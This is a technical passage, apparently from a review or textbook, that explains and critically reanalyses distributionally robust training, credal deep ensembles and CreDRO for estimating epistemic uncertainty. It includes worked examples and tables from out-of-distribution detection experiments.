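CVaR training selects examples by their loss, and a high loss can also come from a wrong label. If 5% of the training examples are mislabelled and the network predicts their correct labels, they will have some of the highest losses. At δ = 0.5 they make up 10% of the weighted data, and at δ = 0.1 they make up half. The network can reduce these losses only by learning the wrong labels.

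DORO (Zhai et al., 2021) removes a small fraction of the highest losses before applying DRO. If the example with a loss of 2.0 is mislabelled, removing it lowers the CVaR at δ = 0.5 from 1.1 to 0.71. But the same example could be a correctly labelled waterbird on land, which is the kind of case DRO is meant to protect. DORO would remove it too, because the loss alone doesn't show whether the label is wrong.

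Ambiguous examples can cause a similar problem even when all the labels are correct. In the earlier training set of ten indistinguishable scans, seven of them healthy, ERM learns a probability of 0.7 for "healthy". The healthy share of the weighted data can range from 0.60 to 0.93 at δ = 0.75, and from 0.4 to 1 at δ = 0.5. With cross-entropy loss, the prediction with the lowest worst-case loss is the distribution in this range with the highest entropy. DRO therefore learns 0.6 at δ = 0.75 and 0.5 at δ = 0.5.

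The uncertainty about these scans is aleatoric, but networks trained at different levels of δ would disagree about them. More data in the same proportions would not remove the disagreement. But the disagreement depends on the rest of the training set. If most other examples are easier, all ten scans can be among the worst half. They then have equal weights at δ = 0.5, and the network again learns 0.7.

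## Ensembles whose members assume different degrees of shift

DRO trains one network for one assumed degree of shift, so getting a credal set from it requires comparing predictions made under different assumptions about the shift. Credal deep ensembles make this comparison within each network, which predicts a lower and an upper probability for each class. CreDRO, a later method from some of the same researchers, compares the predictions of separate networks instead.

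### Two bounds in one network

Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues introduced credal deep ensembles in *Credal Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024). Each network outputs two numbers per class, the midpoint m and the half-length h of an interval of raw scores. The half-length cannot be negative, so the lower score m − h never exceeds the upper score m + h.

Applying softmax separately to the lower and upper scores can produce nonsense. With lower scores (−1, 0, 1) and upper scores (0, 1, 3), the first class gets a lower probability of 0.09 and an upper probability of 0.04. The network therefore uses Interval SoftMax, a normalisation from *CreINNs*:

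lowerₖ = exp(mₖ − hₖ) / [exp(mₖ − hₖ) + Σ exp(mⱼ) over the other classes j]

upperₖ = exp(mₖ + hₖ) / [exp(mₖ + hₖ) + Σ exp(mⱼ) over the other classes j]

Each bound is computed by changing the score of one class while holding the others at their midpoints. The same scores now give the intervals [0.04, 0.10], [0.11, 0.25] and [0.55, 0.90]. The lower bounds always sum to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1, so at least one probability distribution satisfies them all. Some bounds may still not be attained by any such distribution, and tightening them here shrinks the third interval to [0.65, 0.85].

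For a batch of n examples, let uᵢ and lᵢ be the upper and lower probability that the network gives to the correct class of example i. The loss is

(1/n) Σ −log uᵢ + (1/(δn)) Σ −log lᵢ over the δn examples with the lowest lᵢ

The first term is ERM applied to the upper bounds, and the second is CVaR applied to the lower bounds. The upper bounds are meant to reflect the optimistic assumption that test data will resemble the training data, while the lower bounds allow for more hard cases. Every network in the ensemble uses the same δ, normally 0.5.

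For a given selection of worst examples, the loss favours wide intervals on easy examples and narrow ones on hard examples, which is the opposite of what a measure of uncertainty should do. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.5 when h = 0, so that each bound has a loss of 1 bit. Raising h to 1 moves the upper probability to 0.73 and the lower to 0.27, with losses of 0.45 and 1.89 bits. If the example is in the worst half of the batch, its total loss is the upper loss plus twice the lower loss, which rises from 3 to 4.24 bits. If it is in the better half, only the upper loss counts, and the total falls from 1 to 0.45 bits.

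This effect is self-limiting, because widening an interval reduces the lower bound and can push the example into the worst half. At δ = 1 every example is selected and zero width is always best, and Wang and colleagues observed that the bounds then collapse to single values. On unfamiliar inputs, the width depends on how the half-length outputs extrapolate, which the loss doesn't control directly.

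### Averaging the intervals

The ensemble averages its members' lower bounds and, separately, their upper bounds. If one network gives a class the interval [0.60, 0.70] and another gives it [0.80, 0.90], the result is [0.70, 0.80]. Its width is the average of the two widths, so disagreement between the networks does not widen it. Wang and colleagues chose this deliberately, reasoning that the effects of random initialisation would vanish in an infinitely large ensemble, and that the remaining width would mainly represent ignorance about how test data will differ from training data.

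They also tried taking the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound, which gives [0.60, 0.90] in this example. With ensembles of two to ten networks, this overestimated the uncertainty and made the OOD detection scores fluctuate. Averaging made the scores steadier as the ensemble grew.

The main experiments used 15 trained networks of each kind and 15 different ensembles of five drawn from them. The table gives the AUROC for OOD detection in per cent. Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs from 200 classes, and ImageNet-O contains images of objects outside ImageNet's thousand classes. The DRO ensemble consists of ordinary networks all trained at δ = 0.5.

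| Training data and OOD inputs | Deep ensemble, mutual information | Deep ensemble, entropy of the average | DRO ensemble, mutual information | Credal deep ensemble, entropy difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 89.6 | 94.8 | 87.2 | 96.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | 86.9 | 88.8 | 84.6 | 88.1 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 73.8 | 78.5 | 74.4 | 78.6 |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 78.8 | 80.8 | 75.3 | 82.5 |
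| ImageNet, ImageNet-O | 65.0 | 50.2 | not tested | 67.8 |

The credal deep ensemble beats mutual information in every row, but much of its lead on the CIFAR datasets comes from the choice of measure. The entropy of the deep ensemble's averaged prediction almost matches the credal deep ensemble in one row and beats it in another. On ImageNet, though, that entropy does no better than guessing.

Unequal training may explain some of the remaining gains. On ImageNet, the credal networks trained for five passes over the data, against three for the ordinary networks, and at a learning rate ten times higher. Wang and colleagues attribute these differences in training to the changed final layer. With a vision transformer, the credal deep ensemble's AUROC on house numbers was 88.6%, against 77.7% for the deep ensemble, but its members trained for 40 passes and the deep ensemble's for 25. With VGG16,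 an older image classifier, both kinds of network trained for 20 passes, so the comparison is fairer, and the credal deep ensemble was still about three points ahead of the entropy of the average on both tests.

Credal deep ensembles were also more accurate than deep ensembles, by 0.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10, almost 4 on CIFAR-100 and about 0.5 on ImageNet. DRO alone lowered accuracy. Ensembles of the ordinary networks trained at δ = 0.5 were 91.5% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 68.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 93.3% and 75.8% for standard deep ensembles.

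The size of the credal sets depends heavily on δ. Raising δ from 0.5 to 0.625 cut the average entropy difference from 0.36 to 0.06 bits on CIFAR-10 images, and from 1.61 to 0.25 bits on images of house numbers. Detection of unfamiliar inputs hardly changed, because the inputs kept much the same ranking. The entropy difference is therefore useful for ranking inputs, but not as an absolute measure of the model's epistemic uncertainty.

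### How CreDRO trains its members

In CreDRO, which Wang and colleagues presented in 2026, every member is an ordinary network with one probability vector as its output. Each has its own δ, so the members prepare for different degrees of shift. The developers choose the ensemble size M and the lowest level, δ_G, and member i gets

δᵢ = δ_G + (i − 1)(1 − δ_G)/(M − 1)

This spaces the levels evenly from δ_G to 1. For each batch, training does the following for each member:

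1. Compute the member's loss on every example in the batch.
2. Sort the examples from highest to lowest loss.
3. Keep the first δᵢ × (batch size) examples, rounded down.
4. Average the loss over these examples and update the member's weights to reduce it.

The table below gives the levels for five members, batches of 128 and δ_G = 0.5. The last column applies them to the earlier example with eight losses, assuming all five members have those losses.

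| Member | δ | Examples kept from a batch of 128 | Weight of each | Average loss in the earlier example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 64 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 80 | 1.6 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 96 | 1.33 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 112 | 1.14 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1 | 128 | 1 | 0.625 |

Member 5 trains exactly like a member of a deep ensemble. Member 1 trains only on the half of each batch where its own current losses are highest. An example it leaves out now can return later if its loss rises, and another member may keep that example throughout. Every network must still compute its losses on the full batch before sorting, so a low δ saves little time. Training five members on CIFAR-10 took about 5% longer than training an ordinary ensemble.

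For a new input, CreDRO forms a box from the members' predictions and uses the box's entropy difference as the epistemic score. If a single prediction is needed, Wang and colleagues average the members' predictions. At δ_G = 1, all members would train by ERM, and the method would be the same as the credal wrapper.

CreDRO doesn't need the second set of outputs that credal deep ensembles require. It also works with labels that spread probability over several classes. The bounds in a credal deep ensemble don't sum to 1, so its cross-entropy loss makes sense only when each label puts all its probability on one class.

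Wang and colleagues also object that the members of a credal deep ensemble share one δ and therefore disagree mainly because of random initialisation. This is true but has little bearing on the credal sets, because averaging the intervals discards the disagreement. In CreDRO, by contrast, the width of a set comes entirely from disagreement between members.

### The lowest level and the spacing

Wang and colleagues kept δ_G at 0.5 or above because they worried that lower values would select small, unstable subsets of a batch. That concern depends on the batch size, since at δ = 0.3 a batch of 512 would still leave 153 examples. In their work on credal deep ensembles, Wang and colleagues gave a reason that applies to any batch size, which is that the average loss of the selected examples can become too large below 0.5. The lower limit is therefore a practical constraint on training, but it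 also sets the largest shift that any member is trained for.

Which levels count as evenly spaced depends on the scale, as with the cube of unknown size, although even spacing is described as a natural choice that assumes nothing about which δ is right. Spacing the weight limits 1/δ evenly would be just as natural, and would give levels of 0.5, 0.57, 0.67, 0.8 and 1. In practice the choice seems to matter little. OOD detection barely changed when Wang and colleagues tried placing more levels near 0.5 or more near 1. This may be because a box keeps only the extreme predictions. If the probability of a class rises or falls steadily with δ, members 1 and 5 determine its interval and the levels in between have no effect.

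### What the disagreement means

Wang and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement among models trained to allow for different amounts of shift between the training and test distributions. The width of the credal set should therefore reflect how much the prediction depends on the amount of shift assumed.

The ten indistinguishable scans, seven of them healthy, show what this measures when random seeds play no part. If these scans are the whole training set, the members learn the following probabilities of "healthy":

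| δ | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned probability | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

CreDRO's interval is [0.50, 0.70]. It would be the same with 700 healthy scans out of 1,000, so it doesn't reflect the small size of the sample. It is epistemic in the sense that it would shrink if the developers learned that the test data will resemble the training data and raised δ_G.

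The interval does not cover all the shifts that the members allow for. At δ = 0.5 the healthy share can be anything from 0.4 to 1. This includes a clinic where 90% of such scans are healthy, but 0.9 lies outside the interval. The members' predictions all move from 0.7 towards 0.5 because each member minimises its worst-case loss rather than predicting the probabilities in a particular shifted population. A member's δ is therefore better understood as a degree of caution than as a hypothesis about the test data.

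In practice, the members also differ in their random seeds. The variance of a predicted probability p then has two parts:

Var(p) = Var_δ(E_seed[p]) + E_δ[Var_seed(p)]

The first part is the effect of the assumed shift, averaged over seeds. The second is the average effect of the seed at a fixed δ. Suppose that the probability of a class, averaged over seeds, rises evenly from 0.60 for member 1 to 0.64 for member 5, and that at each δ it varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05. The two parts of the variance are then 0.0002 and 0.0025, so about 93% of the total comes from the seeds.

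CreDRO trains one network at each level, so its predictions cannot separate disagreement caused by the assumed shift from disagreement caused by the random seed. Training with five seeds at each of five levels would separate them but require 25 runs. Giving all members the same seed would require fewer runs but would not separate them completely, because Fort and colleagues found differences between runs with the same seed on graphics processors.

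On CIFAR-10 test images, CreDRO's intervals had an average width of 0.018, compared with 0.021 for the credal wrapper, which uses an ordinary ensemble. CreDRO's should have been wider if varying δ simply added disagreement to the usual seed effects, so DRO training must have changed how far the networks' predictions spread on familiar images, perhaps by making the networks more confident. This doesn't rule out a larger effect of δ on unfamiliar images.

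### Errors that the members still share

Like a deep ensemble, CreDRO varies the seed, which gives information about procedural uncertainty. Varying δ adds some information about distributional uncertainty, but only about shifts that change the proportions of the training examples. It can therefore expose a reliance on ink marks only if some cancerous lesions in the training data have no ink marks.

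The members might also disagree about scans from an unfamiliar scanner, because networks whose training concentrated on different examples may have learned different features. But nothing in the training objective ensures that they will disagree.

The other sources remain as hard to detect as before. Members share the same training examples and regularisation, so data uncertainty and estimation bias can go unnoticed. They also share an architecture, so they can all be wrong in the same way. In the straight-line example, fits at CreDRO's five levels would give an interval only about 0.005 wide at x = 2, although the error there would be more than 2.

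The published method covers only classification, but Wang and colleagues sketch a version for regression. Each network would predict a normal distribution, with a mean and a variance. The credal set would be the hull of these distributions, since there are no classes for which to form intervals. If one member predicts a mean of 10 and another a mean of 14, both with a variance of 1, their equal mixture has a mean of 12 and a variance of 5. Noise accounts for 1 of this variance and disagreement between the members for 4. Across the hull, the mean ranges from 10 to 14 and the variance from 1 to 5. Wang and colleagues leave tests of this version to future work and note that measures of credal uncertainty are less developed for regression.

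### Leaving the choice to the user

Another way to handle uncertainty about the right level of caution is to let the user choose it. Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, distinguish the learner, who trains a model, from the operator, who uses it. In their example, an engineer has data from hospitals across Europe and doesn't know whether doctors will use the model there or elsewhere. The engineer could guess that the doctors are risk-averse and train for the worst case, but Singh and colleagues argue that the doctors should decide because they know their own clinics.

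They call the engineer's ignorance "generalisation uncertainty" and say that collecting more data cannot reduce it. As with the unfamiliar scanner, this is true only if the new data come from the same sources.

A credal set of possible test distributions only partly ranks the candidate networks. One network is clearly better than another only if its expected loss is at least as low under every distribution in the set. Suppose network 1 has average losses of 0.2 and 0.8 at two hospitals, and network 2 has 0.5 and 0.6. Each network has the lower loss at one hospital, so neither is clearly better. With CVaR over the two hospitals, network 1 has the lower loss when δ is above 0.83, and network 2 does when δ is below 0.83.

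Imprecise learning trains one network for all such levels. The network takes the level, called λ, as an extra input, which the operator sets when using the network. During training nobody knows which λ the operator will choose, so an update should not improve the result at one level by making it worse at another. According to a blog post on the method, *Imprecise Learning* (2024), each update therefore weights the levels so that their combined gradient is as short as possible.

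With two levels and two trainable weights, for example, the gradients might be (1, 0) and (−2, 1). Weighting them equally gives (−0.5, 0.5), and a small step in the opposite direction would increase the loss at the first level. The shortest combination has weights of 0.7 and 0.3, which gives (0.1, 0.3), and a small step against it lowers both losses. If the shortest combination is zero, no such step can lower the loss at every level.

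CreDRO and imprecise learning both cover a range of levels, but CreDRO reports the differences between levels as uncertainty and weights each level equally in its averaged prediction. Imprecise learning treats the level as a matter of preference and gives the operator the prediction for one chosen λ. In principle, one could also run its single network at several values of λ and form an interval from the predictions. Differences in seed could not cause the spread between these predictions, since they would all come from the same trained weights, but a new training run might produce a different interval.

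## What the experiments with shift-trained ensembles show

CreDRO makes two changes to an ordinary deep ensemble. It trains the members at different levels of δ and turns their predictions into a credal set. Wang and colleagues report that it consistently outperforms the leading credal methods, and they take this as a sign that DRO gives much better estimates of epistemic uncertainty than random initialisation does. CreDRO does outperform those methods in nearly all of their tests, but the conclusion about DRO is true only if the assumed shifts cause the improvement, and the published tables leave considerable doubt about that.

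### The two changes, separately and together

The main test follows the set-up of *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*. Each ensemble consists of 20 ResNet18 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and the results are averages over three runs. The test measures how well the epistemic scores separate CIFAR-10 test images from images in five other datasets: SVHN (house numbers), Places365 (scenes), CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and ImageNet.

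Wang and colleagues also used mutual information to score an ensemble trained like CreDRO, without forming credal sets. Its results, with those of the ordinary ensemble and the credal wrapper, show how the training and the credal sets each perform alone. The table shows the AUROC in per cent, with δ_G = 0.5 wherever DRO is used.

| OOD inputs | Ordinary ensemble | DRO only | Credal set only | Both (CreDRO) |
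|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 94.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 97.4 |
| Scenes | 90.0 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.6 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 92.5 |
| Clothing | 92.9 | 94.0 | 95.2 | 96.4 |
| ImageNet | 88.9 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 91.1 |

On CIFAR-100 images, each change alone adds 1.0 point and both together add 1.9. The gains also roughly add up on scenes and clothing. On house numbers, the combination gains 2.6 points, more than the sum of the separate gains. This cuts the share of image pairs that the score puts in the wrong order from 5.2% to 2.6%. The standard deviations over the three runs are at most 0.3 points, so most of these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

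The column for the credal set alone also includes the effect of changing the measure from mutual information to the entropy difference. The column for DRO alone doesn't, since both ensembles in that comparison use mutual information. The gain from DRO is nearly the same on all five datasets, between 0.9 and 1.1 points, even though house numbers and CIFAR-100 images differ from the training data in very different ways.

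The ImageNet row probably exaggerates CreDRO's lead over the other credal methods. On ImageNet, going from 15 to 20 members slightly improves the ordinary ensemble and both DRO versions, but it lowers the credal wrapper, credal ensembling, relative likelihood and credal deep ensembles by 0.9 to 1.2 points. The 20-member scores of these last four methods and the accuracies of their individual members match those in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* to the last digit. Wang and colleagues therefore seem to have reused the earlier results, and the two studies may not have used the same ImageNet images. The earlier paper cites the full ImageNet in one place and Tiny ImageNet in another. With 15 members, the four scores in the row are 88.7, 89.8, 89.9 and 90.9, so each change again contributes about one point. CreDRO then leads the best of the other credal methods by 0.8 points instead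 of 2.1.

CreDRO performs best at every ensemble size from 5 to 20. Five of its networks detect out-of-distribution images about as well as 15 ordinary networks with a credal wrapper. The AUROCs are 91.4% and 91.5% on CIFAR-100, and they differ by at most half a point on the other datasets. Training with DRO takes only slightly longer, so using the five CreDRO networks instead would save about two thirds of the computation.

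### How much the box contributes

Using the hull instead of the box lowers CreDRO's AUROC by 0.4 to 1.0 points with five ensemble members. The difference shrinks as the ensemble grows. On clothing, for example, it falls from 1.0 point with five members to 0.4 with 20.

Wang and colleagues explain that the box's extra distributions raise the scores of foreign images more than those of familiar ones. With five members, the average score on CIFAR-10 test images is 0.198 bits for the box and 0.187 for the hull, a difference of 6%. The relative gaps they report between familiar and foreign images imply CIFAR-100 averages of about 1.28 bits for the box and 1.15 for the hull, a difference of 11%.

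However, a larger average gap doesn't always mean better detection. As the ensemble grows from 5 to 20 members, the relative gap for the box on CIFAR-100 shrinks from 0.845 to 0.827, while the AUROC rises from 91.4% to 92.5%. The AUROC depends on how much the two groups of scores overlap, which the averages don't measure.

The AUROC also doesn't measure the error rate at a particular threshold. When the threshold is set to classify 95% of one group of images correctly, CreDRO with five members misclassifies 29.8% of the other group on CIFAR-100 and 42.1% on ImageNet. With 20 members, it misclassifies 27.6% and 37.2%. With five members, using the hull instead of the box changes the error rate by at most 0.2 percentage points on either dataset.

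### Corrupted images

CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C contain the original test images with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, so only image quality changes and the classes stay the same. Wang and colleagues tested whether epistemic scores separate the corrupted images from the clean ones. For CIFAR-10 they fine-tuned ResNet50, a larger pretrained network, for 20 passes over the data, and for CIFAR-100 they trained another type of residual network from scratch for 200 passes.

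The experiments mainly compared CreDRO with two other methods that use DRO: credal deep ensembles, and ensembles trained like CreDRO but scored by mutual information. Over 15 runs, CreDRO detected the corruptions better than either. But this doesn't show what DRO contributes, because neither baseline is an ordinary ensemble. On CIFAR-100, credal deep ensembles have no result because their intervals were too narrow for the entropy calculation, so the remaining comparison is between two scores for the same kind of training.

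An ordinary ensemble would have been an especially useful comparison on CIFAR-10. When all members start from a pretrained network, changing the seed tends to make less difference, so training them at different levels of δ could add more compared with changing the seed.

On CIFAR-100, detection didn't improve steadily as the corruption became more severe. Wang and colleagues suggest this is partly because the severity levels reflect human perception, and they note that researchers don't all agree that detection should always improve with severity.

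### Tissue slides from new scanners

The most realistic test uses Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients at five Dutch medical centres. The task is to decide whether a small section of a slide contains tumour. The networks trained on 383,406 sections from three centres, all scanned with 3DHistech devices. The test set has 255,968 sections from the other two centres, which use Philips and Hamamatsu scanners, so both the hospital and the scanner differ from those in training.

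Wang and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks and repeated the experiment five times. Because there are only two classes, they used the width of the interval for the probability of tumour as the epistemic score. CreDRO had a larger area under the accuracy-rejection curve than the ordinary ensemble or the credal deep ensemble. Wang and colleagues designed the credal deep ensemble's intervals to reflect uncertainty about the future data distribution, but its accuracy fell as it rejected more cases, so using its score was worse than rejecting cases at random.

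A more accurate classifier can have a higher accuracy-rejection curve even if its uncertainty scores are no better. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured the share of the possible improvement that rejection achieves:

relative improvement = [A(r) − A(0)] / [1 − A(0)]

Here A(r) is the accuracy after rejecting a share r of the cases. If rejection raises accuracy from 90% to 95%, the relative improvement is 0.5, the same as for a rise from 80% to 90%. CreDRO also did best on this measure.

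The experiments don't include an ordinary ensemble scored by interval width, which would require no further training, or CreDRO's networks scored by mutual information. If the ordinary ensemble was scored by mutual information here, as in the main test, CreDRO's advantage could come from its training, its measure or both.

The result also doesn't show that training prepared the members for this particular shift. The training data contain no slides from Philips or Hamamatsu scanners, so DRO gives such slides no weight at any δ. Any benefit from DRO must be indirect. For example, networks whose training emphasized different slides may have learned to use different features.

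### Almost the same gain with almost no assumed shift

The doubts about the cause of CreDRO's gain come from comparing the study's tables, and Wang and colleagues do not raise them. The clearest reason for doubt is their test of the lowest level, δ_G, with five ensemble members. The table gives the AUROC in per cent.

| Method | House numbers | Scenes | CIFAR-100 | Clothing | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
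| Credal wrapper | 93.8 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 94.1 | 88.8 |
| CreDRO, δ_G = 0.9 | 96.1 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 95.1 | 89.8 |
| CreDRO, δ_G = 0.7 | 95.8 | 91.5 | 91.2 | 94.9 | 89.6 |
| CreDRO, δ_G = 0.5 | 96.6 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 95.1 | 89.8 |

At δ_G = 0.9, the five members keep 115, 118, 121, 124 and 128 of the 128 examples in each batch. A subgroup that makes up 10% of the training data can grow to at most 11.1%, compared with 20% at δ_G = 0.5. Yet CreDRO retains its whole gain over the credal wrapper on four datasets, and 2.3 points of its 2.8-point gain on house numbers.

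Wang and colleagues explain this stability by noting that δ_G is only one belief about the worst case, while the ensemble combines several levels. That would explain why a moderate change in δ_G has little effect. But at δ_G = 0.9, every level is between 0.9 and 1, so no member allows for much shift.

CreDRO and the credal wrapper are the same method at δ_G = 1, but their scores don't come closer as δ_G increases to 0.9. The scores should come closer if the assumed shift produced the gain. Either a very small amount of DRO is enough for the full benefit, or CreDRO's networks differ from the ordinary ones in some other way.

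It is hard to see why such a small amount would be enough. Late in training, a network usually fits most examples well, so the easiest tenth of a batch contributes little to the update. Leaving it out and averaging over 115 examples instead of 128 makes the update about 11% larger, much like a slightly higher learning rate. This could affect the result, but it would have little to do with preparing the network for a different test distribution.

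### A more accurate network at δ = 1

The accuracies of the individual members suggest that the training settings may have differed. In the 20-member ensembles, ordinary networks average 94.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, ranging from 94.1% to 94.5%, while CreDRO's members average 95.4%. Wang and colleagues conclude that DRO improves the accuracy of individual members.

This explanation doesn't fit CreDRO's last member. Its δ is 1, so it trains by ERM and should be about as accurate as an ordinary network. But it reaches 95.6%, the highest accuracy in the ensemble, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points over the three runs. The first member, at δ = 0.5, reaches 95.4%. Accuracy hardly changes with δ, and the advantage over the ordinary networks remains at δ = 1, where DRO has no effect.

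In the earlier tests of credal deep ensembles, ensembles of ordinary networks trained with DRO were less accurate than standard ensembles. This result also makes it less likely that DRO explains the higher accuracy of CreDRO's members.

The settings may have differed in momentum, which carries part of each weight update over to the next. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* mentions momentum for CIFAR-10 only for its Bayesian baseline, which needed it to learn effectively, so the ordinary networks may have trained without it. Wang and colleagues state that they used the same settings for CreDRO as for the baselines, and their list of settings for this test doesn't include momentum. A difference in momentum is therefore only a guess, but some difference in training would explain the accuracy of the last member.

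The tests with wrong labels, which used five members, don't show the same advantage. With 10% of the training labels wrong, CreDRO's δ = 1 member was 90.2% accurate, compared with an average of 89.6% for the credal wrapper's members. With 20% wrong, it was less accurate than their average, at 83.8% compared with 84.4%. A setting that helps with clean labels may not help with noisy ones, so these results don't rule out a difference in settings in the main test. But they make it less certain that such a difference affected all the experiments, including the one that varied δ_G.

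### What better members could explain

More accurate networks may well produce better uncertainty scores. In *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, lowering α from 1 to 0.95 reduced the members' average accuracy from 93.5% to 90.9% and the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images as OOD from 91.6% to 90.1%.

This comparison is only suggestive, because the networks with lower α also stopped training earlier. Accuracy doesn't fully determine the results, since at α = 1 relative likelihood matched the credal wrapper on CIFAR-100 with members that were 0.7 points less accurate. Even so, CreDRO's 1.1-point advantage in accuracy could account for part of its 0.9-point lead over the credal wrapper.

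CreDRO has a similar advantage when each ensemble's predictions are averaged. It is 96.4% accurate, against 95.7% for the ordinary ensemble, and its expected calibration error is 0.0038, against 0.0051. This error is the gap between the confidence of predictions and the share that are correct, averaged over ten ranges of confidence. Both results fit the claim that DRO improves the ensemble, but they could also arise if CreDRO's networks had trained under better settings.

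### Narrower intervals on familiar images

Better-trained members would also explain why CreDRO's intervals on familiar images are narrower than the credal wrapper's (0.018 against 0.021), since the predictions of confident, correct networks can differ only slightly. These widths are probably for five members, because *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* gives a result equivalent to a width of 0.037 for a credal wrapper with 20 members.

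The effect of δ_G on the width could help to distinguish between the explanations. Wang and colleagues write that smaller values of δ_G generally produce larger credal sets, as one would expect if the assumed shifts cause disagreement. But according to the caption of the figure they cite, larger values produce larger sets.

If the text is right, the width should fall below 0.018 as δ_G rises from 0.5 to 1. At δ_G = 1 the method is the credal wrapper, whose width is 0.021, so a difference in training would be the natural explanation for the larger width. If the caption is right, the width could rise smoothly from 0.018 to 0.021 without a difference in training. But then the members would agree more when more shift is assumed, at least on the images measured, which is hard to reconcile with the width representing uncertainty about shift.

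### Wrong labels

Mislabeled examples tend to have high losses, so they can make up different shares of the examples that CreDRO's members learn from. If 20% of the labels are wrong, mislabeled examples could make up about 40% of what the member at δ = 0.5 keeps, but only 20% of what the member at δ = 1 uses. The members could then disagree because of the wrong labels rather than because they assume different test conditions.

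In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues describe CreDRO as robust to symmetric label noise, meaning wrong labels spread evenly over the classes, but there is at least one clear exception. With 20% wrong labels, credal deep ensembles detected clothing images with an AUROC of 93.3%, compared with 89.8% for CreDRO. With clean labels and five members, CreDRO had the higher AUROC, 95.1% to 94.1%. Credal deep ensembles may suffer less because they apply CVaR only to the lower bounds, while the upper bounds learn from every example, though this result alone doesn't test that explanation.

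Wrong labels reduced the members' accuracies less than one might expect. With 20% wrong labels, accuracy ranged from 85.4% for the first CreDRO member, which concentrated most on high losses, to 83.8% for the last. The first member may still do well partly because the wrong labels are spread over many classes. Even if 40% of the selected labels are wrong, the correct class remains by far the most common label among similar images. This would not explain why the first member does better than the others.

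Wang and colleagues also tested a control that reweights the training examples at random instead of by their losses. With 20% wrong labels, its members were 82.7% accurate on average, compared with 84.7% for CreDRO and 84.4% for ordinary networks. Accuracy rose from 81.3% for the control's first member to 84.1% for its last, the reverse of the pattern in CreDRO. Selecting examples by loss therefore has its own effect, and the benefit to accuracy doesn't come from reweighting itself.

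This supports their view that CreDRO does more than add arbitrary variety. But they ran the control only with noisy labels, where the losses also help to distinguish correct labels from wrong ones. The control therefore can't show whether random reweighting would achieve the same gain in the main test, where the labels are clean.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

The most direct control is to run CreDRO's training code with δ_G = 1, so that every member trains by ERM with all other settings unchanged. With five members, an AUROC near 91.4% on CIFAR-100 images would mean that DRO is not the source of the gain, while one near 90.4% would mean that even a small departure from ERM has a large effect. Training five ordinary networks took 6,260 seconds, less than two hours, on one graphics processor. Wang and colleagues have released their core code, so other researchers could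 run this test.

A second control would give all members the same δ, for example 0.75, the average of the five levels at δ_G = 0.5. The main test can't show whether varying δ between members matters, because the version of CreDRO scored by mutual information also varies it. If members with a shared δ did equally well, DRO might be useful because it changes every network, and the members' assumptions would not need to differ.

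Some indirect evidence suggests that training at different levels helps. In the study of credal deep ensembles, ordinary networks all trained at δ = 0.5 detected house numbers worse than a standard ensemble did. In CreDRO's main test, networks trained at different levels detected house numbers better than a standard ensemble did. Both comparisons use mutual information, but the two studies trained their networks differently. If CreDRO's networks also had better settings than their baseline, the reversal may have nothing to do with the levels.

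A third control would match accuracy, either by tuning the ordinary networks until they reach 95.4% or by stopping CreDRO's networks at 94.3%, and compare scores on the same foreign images. Tuning the ordinary networks would be the better test, because stopping networks early can affect their disagreement in other ways. If CreDRO still led by about a point, its higher accuracy could not explain the lead. Testing whether the different assumptions about shift are responsible would still require members with a shared δ.

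## Whether the sets widen under shift and contain the true probabilities

A credal set should contain the true class probabilities, and it should widen when test data depart from the training data and the predictions become less reliable. OOD detection doesn't test either property directly. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so a higher AUROC doesn't show that a credal set is right.

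### A perfect ranking without a correct set

Suppose a model predicts an interval for the probability that a scan is healthy and uses the interval's width as its uncertainty score. Three scans come from a familiar scanner and three from a new one.

| Scan | True probability | Predicted interval | Interval ten times wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar 1 | 0.85 | [0.89, 0.90] | [0.845, 0.945] |
| Familiar 2 | 0.75 | [0.82, 0.84] | [0.73, 0.93] |
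| Familiar 3 | 0.70 | [0.79, 0.82] | [0.655, 0.955] |
| New 1 | 0.60 | [0.73, 0.77] | [0.55, 0.95] |
| New 2 | 0.50 | [0.70, 0.75] | [0.475, 0.975] |
| New 3 | 0.40 | [0.66, 0.72] | [0.39, 0.99] |

Every predicted interval for the new scanner is wider than every one for the familiar scanner, so the AUROC is 100%, but no interval contains the true probability. An ensemble could produce such intervals if its members shared a bias towards "healthy". Jiménez and colleagues argue that the spread of the members' predictions cannot show such a bias.

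The last column shows each interval stretched around its midpoint. Every interval now contains the true probability, but the ranking is the same, so the AUROC is still 100%. Any rescaling that preserves the order leaves both the AUROC and the accuracy-rejection curve unchanged.

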